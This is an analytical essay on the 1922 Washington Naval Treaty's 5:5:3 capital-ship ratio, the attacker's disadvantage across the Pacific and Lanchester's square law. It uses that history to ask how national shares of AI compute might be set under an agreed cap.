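# Strategic sufficiency: inferior naval ratios, the defender's advantage, and shares of AI compute

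## The 1922 naval ratio and the question of how much is enough

Strategic sufficiency means having enough force for a stated purpose, usually defence, without matching the rival. Between 1907 and 1936, naval officers in Tokyo and Washington argued over how large the Japanese fleet had to be, as a percentage of the American fleet, to defend its home waters against an attack from across the Pacific. One answer was 60 percent, but the Japanese naval staff insisted on 70. A similar question now arises for AI compute, the processing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. If governments ever agreed to limit compute, they would have to decide how much each could have, and some would probably end up with less than others.

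### The Washington Conference

The Washington Conference made the argument over percentages a matter of treaty law. According to Nakatani's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), it ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 and dealt mainly with naval disarmament and the status of China. The United States, Britain and Japan were by then entering a race to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which people measured a navy. Japan could not pay for its planned "eight-eight fleet" of eight ships of each type. The naval historian John Maurer, in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, puts the Japanese naval budget at about 85 million yen in 1915 and 484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of national spending. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, and its prime minister, David Lloyd George, dreaded a building contest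 with the Americans. All three governments therefore had reason to stop, if they could do so in a tolerable position.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, presided over the conference. The other delegations expected a speech of welcome, but he proposed a list of ships to scrap. Under his plan, which appears in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), nobody would start a new capital ship for at least ten years. The United States would scrap 15 capital ships under construction, on which it had already spent over $330 million. Britain would give up four new ships, and Japan would give up seven, plus eight more that were only planned. All three would also scrap older vessels. A week later, The Spectator (1921) reported that the United States would keep 18 capital ships, Britain 22 and Japan 10. The American and British fleets would each be capped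 at 500,000 tons and the Japanese fleet at about 300,000, a ratio of 10:10:6, which newspapers also wrote as 5:5:3. Because the ratio was based on tonnage rather than the number of ships, Britain could keep more ships than the United States and still count as its equal.

Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister who led the British delegation, welcomed the plan at once. The Japanese found it harder to answer. Their delegation included two unrelated admirals named Kato. Kato Tomosaburo, its head, had been navy minister since 1915 and had won the government's approval for the eight-eight fleet. The National Diet Library's *KATO Tomosaburo* records that he had also served as chief of staff of the Combined Fleet in the war against Russia. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, whose given name EBSCO reads as Hiroharu, was the delegation's senior naval expert. Tomosaburo was willing to accept 60 percent but Kanji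 was not, and the dispute continued long after the conference.

Kato Tomosaburo publicly asked for a proportion "slightly greater than 60 percent", citing Japan's geographical position. Hughes quoted the statement in a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). *Memorandum of Conversation*, a 1936 State Department record by Pell, reproduces minutes of a private meeting on 2 December 1921. Kato told Hughes and Balfour there that he believed Japan had a right to 70 percent in capital ships, and that Japanese experts had worked out the 10:10:7 ratio in Tokyo some time before. He also wanted to save the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list that had been commissioned two days earlier. He asked the two men what arguments he could use to justify 60 percent to his own people if he conceded it.

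The Americans had based the 60 percent figure on existing strength, and Hughes thought it generous, since on his count the true proportion was "nearer 10–5 than 10–6". Japan accepted it in mid-December in return for a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases in most of the three powers' western Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines and Formosa. Papers Past's *Disarmament*, a press cable of 14 December, described the acceptance as unconditional. This is hard to reconcile with the minutes, in which Kato raised the freeze as something that would help him accept 60 percent. By 16 December, the New Zealand Herald's *The Naval Ratio* (1921) had reported an official announcement from Tokyo.

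Kato also kept the *Mutsu*. To balance it, the United States gained the right to complete two more ships and Britain the right to build two more. The ceilings all rose by 5 percent, to 525,000 and 315,000 tons, so the ratio did not change. The final text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), also set allowances for France and Italy. The percentages below are calculated from its tonnages.

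| Power | Capital-ship allowance (tons) | Ratio to the United States | Share of the five-power total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 30.6% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 30.6% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 18.4% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% | 10.2% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% | 10.2% |

A ratio compares two parties, while a share compares one party with the whole, and the two are easy to confuse. Japan's 60 percent is a ratio. If one counts only the American and Japanese fleets, the same 10:6 gives shares of 62.5 and 37.5 percent. (The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* gives the three-power ratio as 15:15:10, which would have meant 67 percent for Japan. It looks like a slip for 15:15:9, the number of ships of the maximum size that would fit into the three allowances.)

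Hughes had proposed the same 60 percent for cruisers, destroyers, submarines and aircraft carriers. Of these, the treaty applied it only to carriers. It set no totals for the other three types, and the same governments quarrelled over these auxiliary vessels again in 1927 and 1930.

The difference between the 60 percent Japan received and the 70 percent it sought was small in tons. Seventy percent of the American allowance would have been 367,500 tons, or 52,500 more than Japan received. The treaty limited a capital ship to 35,000 tons, so the difference equaled one and a half ships of the maximum size. The officers who fought so hard over it must have believed that something important happened between 60 and 70 percent, unless the number mattered to them for another reason, such as rank.

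### Superiority, parity and sufficiency

The navies' relative rank mattered in the negotiations because the delegates had different aims and often confused them. A navy may aim for superiority, parity or sufficiency.

Superiority means being stronger than the rival. British governments had long taken the need for it for granted, since the home islands depended on imported food and raw materials, and long sea routes held the empire together. Lloyd George said he would "pawn his shirt" before he let America dominate the seas. But only one party can be superior, so two governments that both insist on superiority cannot reach an agreement.

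In 1922 Britain settled for parity, or equal strength, with the United States. Kato Kanji claimed parity for Japan as well. According to the historian Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Kanji held that a sovereign nation was inherently entitled to 10:10, so 70 percent was already Japan's greatest possible concession. This argument from status would apply equally well to Italy, and it doesn't explain why the concession should stop at 70 percent rather than 65 or 80. Kanji's argument for 70 percent specifically was military, and it belongs to the third aim.

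Sufficiency means having enough to do a particular task. Two rivals can both have it if each wants only to keep the other out and defending is easier than attacking. An unequal treaty can then leave the weaker party safe. But "enough" has no meaning without a specified opponent, place and task, and the Japanese allowance of 315,000 tons shows how much each of these matters.

Japan's relative strength under the 1922 treaty depends on which navies its fleet is compared with. Its allowance was 60 percent of the American allowance and 180 percent of the French. It was 30 percent of the American and British allowances combined, and Kato Kanji left Washington convinced that those two countries were acting in concert.

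Where the fleets fought mattered because an American fleet would be weaker off Luzon than off California. It would have crossed an ocean and would have few places to refuel and repair. The planners estimated that a fleet making such an advance needed to be 50 percent stronger than the defender. A good dockyard at Guam would have reduced that handicap without increasing any navy's tonnage allowance. According to Asada's account in Goldstein and Maurer, Kato Tomosaburo thought the American bases in the Philippines and Guam were more crucial to Pacific strategy than fine bargaining over the ratio.

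"Defending Japan" could mean keeping an invasion force away from the Japanese coast, or the larger task of protecting the shipping on which the country depended. The war plans of 1918 went further still, calling for the Japanese navy to capture the American base in Luzon at the outset, then intercept the American fleet in the western Pacific and annihilate it. A planner in Tokyo could regard all of this as defence because the American fleet would be the one crossing the ocean, though people in Manila would have seen it differently. A claim that some percentage was enough to defend Japan therefore cannot be assessed without knowing which plan the speaker had in mind.

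Hughes declined to discuss any of this. He told his ambassador that Washington had "not selected a ratio for Japan", and that arguing for a higher one from "general assumptions of national needs" meant going back to competitive building. He had a point, since any admiralty can describe a need and outsiders can hardly check it, whereas anybody can count ships. But a ratio based on the fleets of November 1921 reflects how much each country had built by then, not what those fleets could do. If 60 percent was also enough for Japan's defence, that was either a coincidence or a result of the freeze on bases, and it needs a separate argument.

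### AI compute and what a cap would divide

AI compute comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processors and similar accelerators, which do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Developers use these chips to train models, to run the trained models for users, and to run the experiments that lead to better ones. There are two common measures of compute. One is capacity, the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second. The other is the total number of operations a job uses, which is how people usually describe the size of a training run.

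Suppose that a state has 100,000 chips, that each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and that in practice they achieve 40 percent of this. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

A rival with 60,000 of the same chips, using them equally well, can complete the same training run in 150 days, or a run 60 percent as large in 90 days. Once both states have the model, the rival can run six copies for every ten that the leader runs. So a 10:6 ratio in compute is first of all a difference in speed and volume. The ratio does not determine how much a delay of 60 days, or a shortage of four copies in ten, matters.

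Compute is also only an imperfect proxy for capability, much as tonnage was for fighting strength. Hughes's experts advised him that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a navy, but the delegates still had to write rules for calculating a ship's displacement. Chips differ in speed, memory and the connections between them, and a better training method gets more out of the same chips. A state with 60 percent of the leader's compute might have models much worse than the leader's or nearly as good.

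A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on either the compute a party may use in one training run or the total compute it may hold. The naval treaty limited both the size of individual ships and each state's total tonnage. Its ceiling of 35,000 tons for a single capital ship was the same for every signatory. A cap on training runs could also be the same for everyone, so nobody would have to ask whether 60 percent of it was enough. A cap on total holdings would be like the treaty's tonnage table, because the parties would have to agree on a figure for each state.

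Under a cap on compute holdings, a government has to say how much is enough. Without one, a state has as much compute as its money and access to chips allow, and its government never has to name an amount that would satisfy it. Negotiators could give every state the same amount (parity), or freeze the existing proportions, as Hughes did, which favors whoever is ahead at the time. They could also allocate compute by need, as Kato Tomosaburo wanted, in which case a government offered a smaller allowance must work out what it needs the compute for. It might want to protect its computer networks, or to catch up in time if a rival abandoned the agreement and raced ahead. There is no reason to expect the same percentage to be enough for both.

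Two features of the naval case may be missing for AI compute. Kato could suggest that Japan have near equality in vessels "of strictly defensive character", but there is no defensive type of chip, since the same hardware can search software for weaknesses to repair or exploit them. The Pacific itself also helped the defender, and it is not obvious what, if anything, gives the defender similar help when states compare compute.

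There are therefore two questions. The historical one is whether there was a threshold ratio at which Japan could hold its waters and below which it could not, or whether its chances declined a little with every ton it gave up. The other is what would have to be true of AI, and of how states use it, for compute to have such a threshold.

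## Why a fleet that crosses an ocean needs a margin

An American fleet attacking across the Pacific was at a disadvantage for several reasons, which American planners knew well because they had to find the ships and oil to make up for it.

### What the crossing does to the attacker

A fleet that crosses an ocean has to bring tankers to refuel it. According to the historian William Braisted, in Goldstein and Maurer, the American fleet would have had to move 7,000 miles to reach the Philippines, with no adequate base beyond Hawaii. In September 1922 the navy's war planners estimated that supplying it on the way would take 35 percent of the American merchant marine and every American tanker. When Admiral Halsey took 111 ships into the South China Sea in January 1945, they burned 1,599,000 barrels of oil in two weeks, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Needs Lot More Logistics or Different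 Strategy*, or about 1,000 barrels per ship per day. Ships also need fresh water, and in the 1924 war plan the planners counted the lack of distilling ships, which make it from seawater, among their most serious material difficulties.

Warships deteriorate at sea. Weed and barnacles grow on the hulls, so the ships go slower and burn more fuel, and the machinery wears because nobody can shut it down for an overhaul. Even a fleet at home always has some ships out of action. In the First World War the British Grand Fleet worked from bases close to the North Sea, yet by a calculation in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ships Count*, routine refits still took away nearly 15 percent of its strength. An attacker, unlike a defender, can choose to sail when most of its ships are fresh from the yard, but this advantage shrinks with every week at sea.

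Battle damage is harder to repair far from home. A ship with a hole below the waterline usually has to go into a dry dock, and the Americans had none in the western Pacific that could take a battleship. Before the Second World War, the magazine Time gave 2,500 miles as the naval rule of thumb for how far from its base a fleet could safely operate. Beyond that, a damaged ship would be vulnerable to submarines and aircraft on the way back. The planners wanted to bring a floating dry dock, but one large enough for the biggest warships would take 18 months to build, and the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy secretary, would not give it priority over new ships. So the Americans might lose a damaged ship, while the Japanese, close to their own yards, would repair a similar one and send it out again.

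The attacker must also leave some of its strength behind. Tankers and supply ships can barely defend themselves, so warships have to escort them, and any island the fleet captures as a way-station needs a garrison and patrols. The escorts and patrol ships still count toward the attacker's tonnage, but they will not be in the main battle. The planners estimated that the navy had 40 fewer cruisers than it needed to relieve the Philippines.

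Finally, the defender can attack the fleet on its way. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Future Naval War* (1940) lists mines, coastal submarines, motor torpedo boats and shore-based forces among the special hazards of an offensive across an ocean. Many of these weapons are short-ranged, so the defender can use them near home but the attacker cannot easily bring its own. In the 1920s the Americans practised a circular formation to protect the fleet. Submarine scouts formed the outermost ring, followed by rings of destroyers, cruisers and battleships, with the supply ships in the middle. The formation could change direction without breaking up, but it could go no faster than its slowest tanker, which gave the enemy more time to attack.

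### The loss-of-strength gradient

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding named this effect of distance the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes the diagram he used. It places two countries at points along a line and plots each one's military power above it, highest at home and sloping down toward the other country. The countries are equally strong where the slopes cross, and each is stronger on its own side of that point. A country with less total power can therefore still be stronger near its own coast.

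The slope depends on the cost of moving and supplying a force. Logistics in War's *The furthest the weakest* (2018) explains that as a country operates farther from its bases, its lines of communication become longer and more complex, and it can put less strength into the field. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) brings this idea into the debate among political scientists over whether equal or unequal power is more likely to lead to conflict.

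Zimm, in *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, reports that American naval planners used a rule of thumb that a fleet lost 10 percent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base. The rule accounted for poor maintenance, fouled hulls, lower morale and enemy attacks on the way. Zimm takes it from two modern histories, one of them by Sadao Asada, and cites no planning document for it. He adds that the rule was too imprecise to show whether each 10 percent came off the fleet's original strength or its remaining strength, though the planners seem to have meant the original strength.

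Under the first reading, a fleet of 10 has an effective strength of 7 after 3,000 miles. Zimm takes this as the strength of an American fleet in the western Pacific. A Japanese fleet of 7 would then equal it, while a Japanese fleet of 6 would face an opponent about 17 percent stronger. The Americans thought this margin was barely enough. In war games, a direct advance to the Philippines could end in disaster.

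On the second reading, the loss compounds, so after *d* thousand miles the attacker has 0.9^*d* of its original strength. A defending fleet with 60 percent of that original strength equals the attacker at about 4,850 miles, and a 70 percent fleet does at about 3,400. If the attacker instead loses 10 percent of its original strength every thousand miles, the distances are 4,000 and 3,000 miles. By the shortest route, Guam is about 3,300 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor and Manila about 4,600. A Japanese fleet of 60 percent would therefore be weaker than the American fleet off Guam on either reading, and roughly equal to it off Manila.

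In this model, Japan's safety increases gradually with the ratio of its fleet to its opponent's, with no threshold. Raising that ratio from 60 to 70 percent moves the line of equal strength farther from Japan by 1,000 to 1,450 miles. Japan would need a smaller fleet to win close to home than to win off Guam.

The defender also loses strength with distance, which these sums leave out. Manila is about 1,600 nautical miles from Tokyo. If both fleets lost 10 percent per 1,000 miles, the Japanese would need a fleet 64 to 73 percent the size of the American one to be equal off Manila, depending on how the rule is read. Off Tokyo, the Japanese fleet would be at full strength, and an American fleet coming straight from Pearl Harbor would have 67 to 70 percent of its strength left. These figures are close to the ratio the Japanese naval staff wanted, but the rule is so rough that this may be a coincidence.

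A new base changes the calculation, because a fleet can recover there and its distance to the enemy is then measured from the base. If the Americans had a full dockyard at Manila, they could arrive off Tokyo with about 84 percent of their strength, and the Japanese would need 84 percent to match them. The base would help the Americans more than a treaty that held Japan to 60 percent instead of 70. In 1922 the planners concluded that they could blockade Japan only from an advanced base within 500 miles of Tsushima, the strait between Japan and Korea.

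### The three-to-two rule

Under the planners' simpler rule, which leaves out distances, the attacker needs a 50 percent margin, or three ships in total for every two of the defender's. In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the Chief of Naval Operations, declared that the United States needed this margin over Japan to compensate for inadequate American bases in the Pacific.

Coontz, the head of the American navy, applied the same rule to the Atlantic, where the Americans would be the defenders. He thought that with only two ships for Britain's three, the Americans could still prevent the British from using their bases in the western Atlantic. The Japanese navy made much the same argument about the western Pacific, that a smaller fleet could be enough to defend against a stronger one from across the ocean.

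The rule gives a threshold for the defender. If the attacker needs 1.5 times the defender's strength, the defender needs

1 / 1.5 = 0.667, or 66.7 percent

of the attacker's. At 60 percent, the attacker has 100/60 = 1.67 times the defender's strength. That is a margin of 67 percent, more than the rule requires, so it may come. At 70 percent the attacker's margin is 43 percent and it falls short. The Japanese did not need exactly 70 percent to pass the test, since anything above two-thirds would do. Two-thirds of the American treaty allowance was 350,000 tons, so by this rule Japan was short by a single battleship of the largest permitted size.

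According to Asada, the Japanese navy based its 70 percent requirement on the same margin. The navy had adopted 70 percent by 1907, so it did not get the figure from Coontz. In October 1920 Tokyo obtained a copy of a confidential plan for an offensive across the Pacific that three American officers, Yarnell, Frost and Pye, had drafted. From this and other intelligence, the Japanese naval staff gathered that the Americans wanted at least a three-to-two superiority. Asada could not identify the plan in American archives, but he found the plan very similar to a letter that Coontz sent to the navy secretary on 17 February 1920.

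Admiral Kato Kanji took the two navies' agreement as a sign that both had reasoned correctly. Their agreement is some evidence for the rule, since the Americans had a strong incentive to plan for the force they would need. But officers in both countries had read the same naval theorists and played similar war games, so they could have shared a mistake. No fleet had tested the figure by attempting this crossing against a modern opponent.

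The American figures also varied more than the rule suggests. When the State Department asked the General Board for a plan before the Washington Conference, the board wanted a fleet twice the size of Japan's. After the treaty, the navy drew up a Basic Readiness Plan to go with its February 1924 plan for Orange, its code name for Japan. It called for a force 50 percent superior to the Japanese navy, with 50,000 troops, to gather at Hawaii ten days after operations began. But in 1923 the war planners had asked for a margin of only 25 percent in the force that would hurry to Manila.

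For each margin, the table gives the lowest Japanese ratio that would deny it to the Americans. It also gives the margin the Americans would have under each of the two disputed ratios.

| Requirement or ratio | American margin over Japan | Japanese ratio |
|---|---|---|
| General Board, before the conference | 100% | 50% |
| Ratio in the 1922 treaty | 67% | 60% |
| Coontz (1920) and the Basic Readiness Plan | 50% | 66.7% |
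| Ratio sought by the Japanese naval staff | 43% | 70% |
| Planners' estimate for the relief of Manila (1923) | 25% | 80% |

The requirements differ partly because the officers were answering different questions. The General Board was advising on how large a navy to have, and an admiral who wants ships has an incentive to say he needs many. The planners of 1923 wanted to reach Manila before it fell, so they accepted more risk to move quickly. If an American commander had been willing to sail with a margin of 25 percent, a Japanese fleet 70 percent the size of the American one would not have deterred him. The defender can therefore use the three-to-two rule to judge how large a fleet is enough only if the attacker believes in the rule too.

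### The square law

The sums so far treat a fleet of 7 as one-sixth stronger than a fleet of 6. In a gun battle the difference may be larger, for a reason that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester set out in 1914. Suppose that fleets of *A* and *B* ships are fighting and that every ship destroys enemy ships at the same steady rate, *k*. Then *A* shrinks in proportion to the number of ships in *B*, and *B* in proportion to the number in *A*:

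dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA.

A² − B² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. The larger fleet wins, with √(A² − B²) ships left when the smaller one is gone. This is Lanchester's square law, in which a fleet's fighting value grows with the square of its numbers. An extra ship helps twice, because it adds to the fire on the enemy and shortens the time the enemy can fire back.

On this measure, a fleet of 10 has a fighting value of 100, a fleet of 7 has 49 and a fleet of 6 has 36. Raising the defender's ratio from 60 to 70 percent therefore adds 36 percent to its fighting value (49/36 = 1.36) but only 17 percent to its tonnage. This helps explain why the admirals argued so hard over one and a half battleships.

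The square law makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every ship can see and hit every enemy ship, that crews switch at once from a sunken target to one still afloat, and that all the ships are equally good. It also assumes that nobody retreats and no reinforcements arrive. Fractions of ships in the results stand for damage. In a real battle, smoke or distance could keep part of a line of battleships from firing at all. In *Weight of Shell Must Tell*, MacKay, Price and Wood apply the law to the 1916 Battle of Jutland, and they also consider how the fleets were positioned and the commanders' decisions that led to those positions.

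Even if all the assumptions hold, 70 percent is not enough under the square law. Ten ships beat six with eight left, and beat seven with about 7.1 left. In a single battle between complete fleets of equal quality, the smaller one always loses, so the defender can win only if something has weakened or divided the attacker first.

It also matters how the attacker has been weakened. If three of its ten ships drop out on the way, the remaining seven are an even match for a defending fleet of seven. If all ten arrive but each fires at only 70 percent of its normal rate, their fighting value is 0.7 × 10² = 70, against the defender's 7² = 49, and the attacker wins. Sinking or disabling 30 percent of the fleet on the way therefore helps the defender much more than making every ship 30 percent less efficient. The rule of 10 percent per 1,000 miles does not distinguish between these two kinds of loss.

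A divided attacker gives the smaller fleet a better chance. Suppose that the ten ships come in two groups of five, and that the defender meets the first group with its whole fleet before the second can join in. A fleet of 7 wins the first battle and has

√(49 − 25) = √24 ≈ 4.9

ships left. In the second battle it is almost equal to the five fresh attackers, and a few repairs between the two battles could tip the result. A fleet of 6 also wins the first battle, but it has only √(36 − 25) ≈ 3.3 ships left. It loses the second, and the attacker keeps about 3.7 ships. The break-even is √50, or about 7.07, which is 70.7 percent of the attacker's total.

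This is very close to the 70 percent that Japan demanded, but the calculation is best treated as a modern reconstruction, because Asada traces the demand to the 50 percent margin and does not mention a divided fleet. The calculation shows that there is a situation in which 70 percent nearly holds and 60 percent fails badly, but not that anyone in Tokyo had worked this out.

The result also depends on the attacker dividing its fleet exactly in half. If the groups have six ships and four, the defender needs √52 ships, or 7.2. Against three equal groups, it needs only 5.8, so a 60 percent fleet can defeat them one after another.

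American admirals did not want to make this mistake, and the circular formation would have kept the fleet together. But they did divide it in peacetime. In the 1920s the twelve most powerful battleships were in the Pacific, while six older ones were in the Atlantic and would have had to come through the Panama Canal. Japan had ten capital ships under the treaty. If all the ships count as equal, the ten have a fighting value of 100 against 144 for the twelve, so Japan would have lost to the Pacific ships alone, even if it had caught them before the other six arrived.

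### What the sums leave out

All of these calculations assume that the defender can find the attacker. During the 1920s and early 1930s, Japanese officers repeatedly played war games of their plan to wear down the American fleet with submarines and light forces before the main battle. According to Zimm, they never located the fleet and predicted its route precisely and quickly enough to concentrate their attacks. In Fleet Problem No. 5, an American exercise, the force assigned to intercept the fleet and attack its supply ships never met it.

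The same thing had happened in war. In 1905 a Russian fleet sailed halfway round the world to fight Japan, and the Japanese staff officer Akiyama Saneyuki planned for torpedo craft to attack it south of the Tsushima Straits before the main battle. The Russians entered the straits unseen, and according to a U.S. Naval Institute article on Akiyama, Admiral Togo lost the chance to reduce their numbers beforehand. He had counted on doing so, though he won the battle anyway. A defender who needs the attacker to lose a third of its ships on the way takes a considerable risk.

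Ships of the same tonnage may also differ greatly in quality. The American Naval War College calculated a ship's fighting strength by multiplying its "life", the number of heavy shells it could absorb, by its hitting power, which was the rate of fire times the percentage of hits times the damage per hit. After the Bureau of Ordnance warned in October 1922 that British guns outranged American ones, Captain Joseph Reeves of the college compared the two fleets. The treaty had just given them equal tonnage, but he found that the British had three to six times the fighting strength at ranges of 24,000 to 30,000 yards. His figures helped make the case for money to improve the American gun turrets, and they apply only at long range. Still, the gap is far larger than the 36 percent advantage in strength that a fleet of 7 has over a fleet of 6.

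The equations also leave out each side's choice of when to fight. The 1924 war plan let the American commander decide when, how and whether to relieve Manila. He could dash across the Pacific, or advance step by step and capture islands for bases, so that he would no longer be fighting thousands of miles from a repair yard. The Americans eventually chose the slower method. The defender can also keep its fleet in harbour until the odds improve, if it can tolerate losing whatever the attacker takes in the meantime.

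The U.S. Naval Institute's *Aggressive Naval Battle* (1937) counts 99 naval battles. In the 78 where the data show which side had more ships or men, the inferior side won 43 and the superior side 35. The attacker won 80 of the 99, though "attacker" here means the side that pressed the action, which may not have been the side that had come a long way. The count does not prove that numbers are unimportant. Weak fleets often stay in port when they expect to lose, so those battles never enter the record, and those that fought may have had better crews or a chance to surprise the enemy. But the count does suggest that a fleet 60 percent the size of its enemy's is not certain to lose, and that a 50 percent margin does not guarantee the attacker a win.

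The square law also covers only one battle. An attacker that loses that battle but can replace its lost ships may try again a few years later, when the defender's ratio is no longer 60 or 70 percent.

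## The case that 60 percent was enough for Japan

Hughes based the 60 percent ratio on existing fleets, not on an assessment of what Japan needed. In a telegram to the ambassador in Tokyo, held in U.S. State Department records, he explained that his count included the completed part of ships still under construction. Japan had nearer 50 percent by this count, so he considered his offer "very liberal". He said a Japanese request for more based on national needs would be "virtually a rejection of the entire proposal".

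American officials still defended this way of counting in 1930, when the Senate's naval committee held hearings on the London Naval Treaty. The treaty limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and it gave Japan more than 60 percent of the American tonnage in these vessels overall. The U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* (1930) summarizes the testimony of 25 witnesses, all naval officers except Charles Adams, the Secretary of the Navy. Adams argued that negotiators would never agree if they tried to count bases, merchant ships and food supplies as well as warships. He was discussing parity with Britain, but a claim based on Japan's geography would have raised the same difficulty.

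Hughes's method therefore gives no reason to think that 60 percent was enough, but people who thought so had other reasons. American admirals pointed to the distance their fleet would have to cover. Kato Tomosaburo thought Japan's industry mattered more than its ratio, and in 1928 a committee of Japanese officers argued that the treaty was worth having because it limited the Americans.

### Fighting close to home

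In 1927 the three main naval powers met at Geneva to discuss cruisers, destroyers and submarines. According to Asada's account in Goldstein and Maurer, Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior naval adviser to the American delegation, told the Japanese informally before the conference that even 50 percent would practically assure them of parity in their home waters. In Jones's view, 60 percent was therefore already too generous, and 70 percent would destroy the naval balance.

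If 50 percent meant parity, an American fleet of 10 would have the strength of 5 by the time it fought in Japanese waters, and a Japanese fleet of 6 would be a fifth stronger. The American planners' usual estimate, that the attacker needed three ships for every two of the defender's, implies a smaller loss, from 10 to about 6.7.

Jones had a motive for telling the Japanese that they would be safe with less, since he wanted them to accept 60 percent. He warned that the United States would otherwise reach that ratio by outbuilding them. But he said much the same about Japan's safety to his own side. In testimony that the U.S. Senate published, he called 5:3 "in reality" 5:5, because the Americans had no bases in the western Pacific. He said they would need as many as three ships to keep one operating there.

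Other officers agreed. Admiral Charles F. Hughes, the Chief of Naval Operations (not the Secretary of State), thought 5:3 would put the two fleets on an equal footing, since it roughly made up for the distance and the lack of bases. Coontz, who in 1920 had asked for a margin of three to two, now thought 5:3 gave the Americans about an equal chance. Yarnell, one of the three officers who had drafted the 1920 plan for an offensive, went further, saying that parity with Japan required a fleet about twice the size of Japan's, and that a reasonable chance of reaching the Philippines also required dry docks and a fortified base there.

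Rear Admiral Ridley McLean gave the distances behind these judgments. The Philippines were within 300 miles of one Japanese base and within 1,500 miles of all of them, while Japan's possessions were 4,000 miles from Honolulu, the nearest real American base. The London treaty allowed each country 52,700 tons of submarines, but McLean doubted that the Americans could operate even half of theirs in Asian waters, because they also had to guard Hawaii and the Panama Canal. Japan could use its whole force against the American fleet, so equal tonnage would give it a superiority of at least two to one where the fighting took place.

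Aircraft were increasing this advantage. Reeves, who had compared the British and American battleships in the 1920s and was now a rear admiral, pointed out that Japan could use shore-based planes in any battle near its own territory, while the attacker would have only the planes it had brought. He thought Japan's ratio should fall below 60 percent to offset this.

Most of these officers were criticising the London treaty for giving away too much, so they were probably inclined to describe Japan as strong. Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation, also thought the Americans would need twice Japan's sea power for a reasonable chance in a war. His testimony counts for more because he supported the treaty, and this view did not help his case.

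Another reason for caution is that several officers put the point of equality exactly at 5:3, the ratio they had been planning with for eight years. They offered this as a professional judgment, without a calculation. Under the rule of thumb of 10 percent per 1,000 miles, an American fleet off Tokyo would still be stronger than a Japanese fleet of 60 percent. For 60 percent to be enough, the Americans had to lose or leave behind about 40 percent of their strength. Submarines, shore-based aircraft and the need to guard other places might account for the difference, but nobody could be sure before a war.

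The case also depends on equal strength in battle being enough for Japan. An even battle would not have made Japan confident of winning, but Japan would also be safe if the American commander decided not to come. Rear Admiral Taylor, the navy's director of war plans, thought that 5:3 gave the Americans a "sporting chance", and Reeves called it a "bare chance of success". A government would need a strong reason to risk its main fleet on odds like these, thousands of miles from the nearest dry dock. Maurer, in The National Interest, describes Japan's treaty fleet as a "minimum deterrent" in this sense.

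The freeze on bases was an essential part of the argument. The U.S. Naval Institute describes it as a way to make it hard for the fleets to reach each other, which improved Japan's odds in a battle. Maurer thinks Hughes gave up little by agreeing to it, since Congress would not have paid for major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. Japan still gained something, because without the treaty its safety would have depended on Congress continuing to refuse the money.

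### The industry behind the fleet

Kato Tomosaburo doubted that the opening battle would settle a war with the United States, so his case for accepting 60 percent did not depend on Japan winning off its own coast. Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer traces this view to the First World War, which had shown that modern wars could be long and that countries fought them with their whole economies. Kato concluded that no fleet would be adequate without industrial and commercial power behind it, and that Japan should therefore be content with a peacetime navy in proportion to its national strength.

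An example with invented numbers shows why he might not have cared much about the ratio at the start. Suppose the Americans begin a war with ten ships and build two a year, Japan builds one every two years, and neither side loses any. After three years, a Japanese fleet that started with seven ships has fallen from 70 to 53 percent of the American fleet (8.5 ships to 16), and one that started with six has fallen from 60 to 47 percent. The extra ship helps, but in both cases Japan ends up with about half as many ships as the United States.

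Kato had reached this conclusion well before the conference. He was the architect of the eight-eight fleet, yet in February 1919 he told a budget subcommittee of the Diet, the Japanese parliament, that if Japan tried to compete with the United States it was "a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". In July 1921 the navy's committee on arms limitation told him that Japan "absolutely" required 70 percent or more, but he ignored it because he wanted a free hand in Washington. Hughes's opening speech left him dumbfounded, but he decided at once that Japan had to accept the plan. He still asked for 70 percent in the negotiations, which suggests he would have liked the extra ships, but not that he thought Japan was in danger without them.

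He believed the essence of national defence was to avoid war with America through diplomacy. A treaty that improved relations could therefore make Japan safer even if it left the navy smaller. According to the National WWII Museum, he also recognised that mutual limits had the benefit of shrinking the American fleet.

The treaty also saved money that politicians in Tokyo wanted for other purposes. Takahashi Korekiyo, finance minister and then prime minister, wanted to spend less on the armed services and more on infrastructure and education. According to The National Interest, he told the Diet that because of the conference Japan could cut its military spending and "have a little surplus for the future". In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), a less friendly commentator also thought that slower naval competition might save Japan from ruin,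 and might even save its government from having to start a war early to justify its naval spending.

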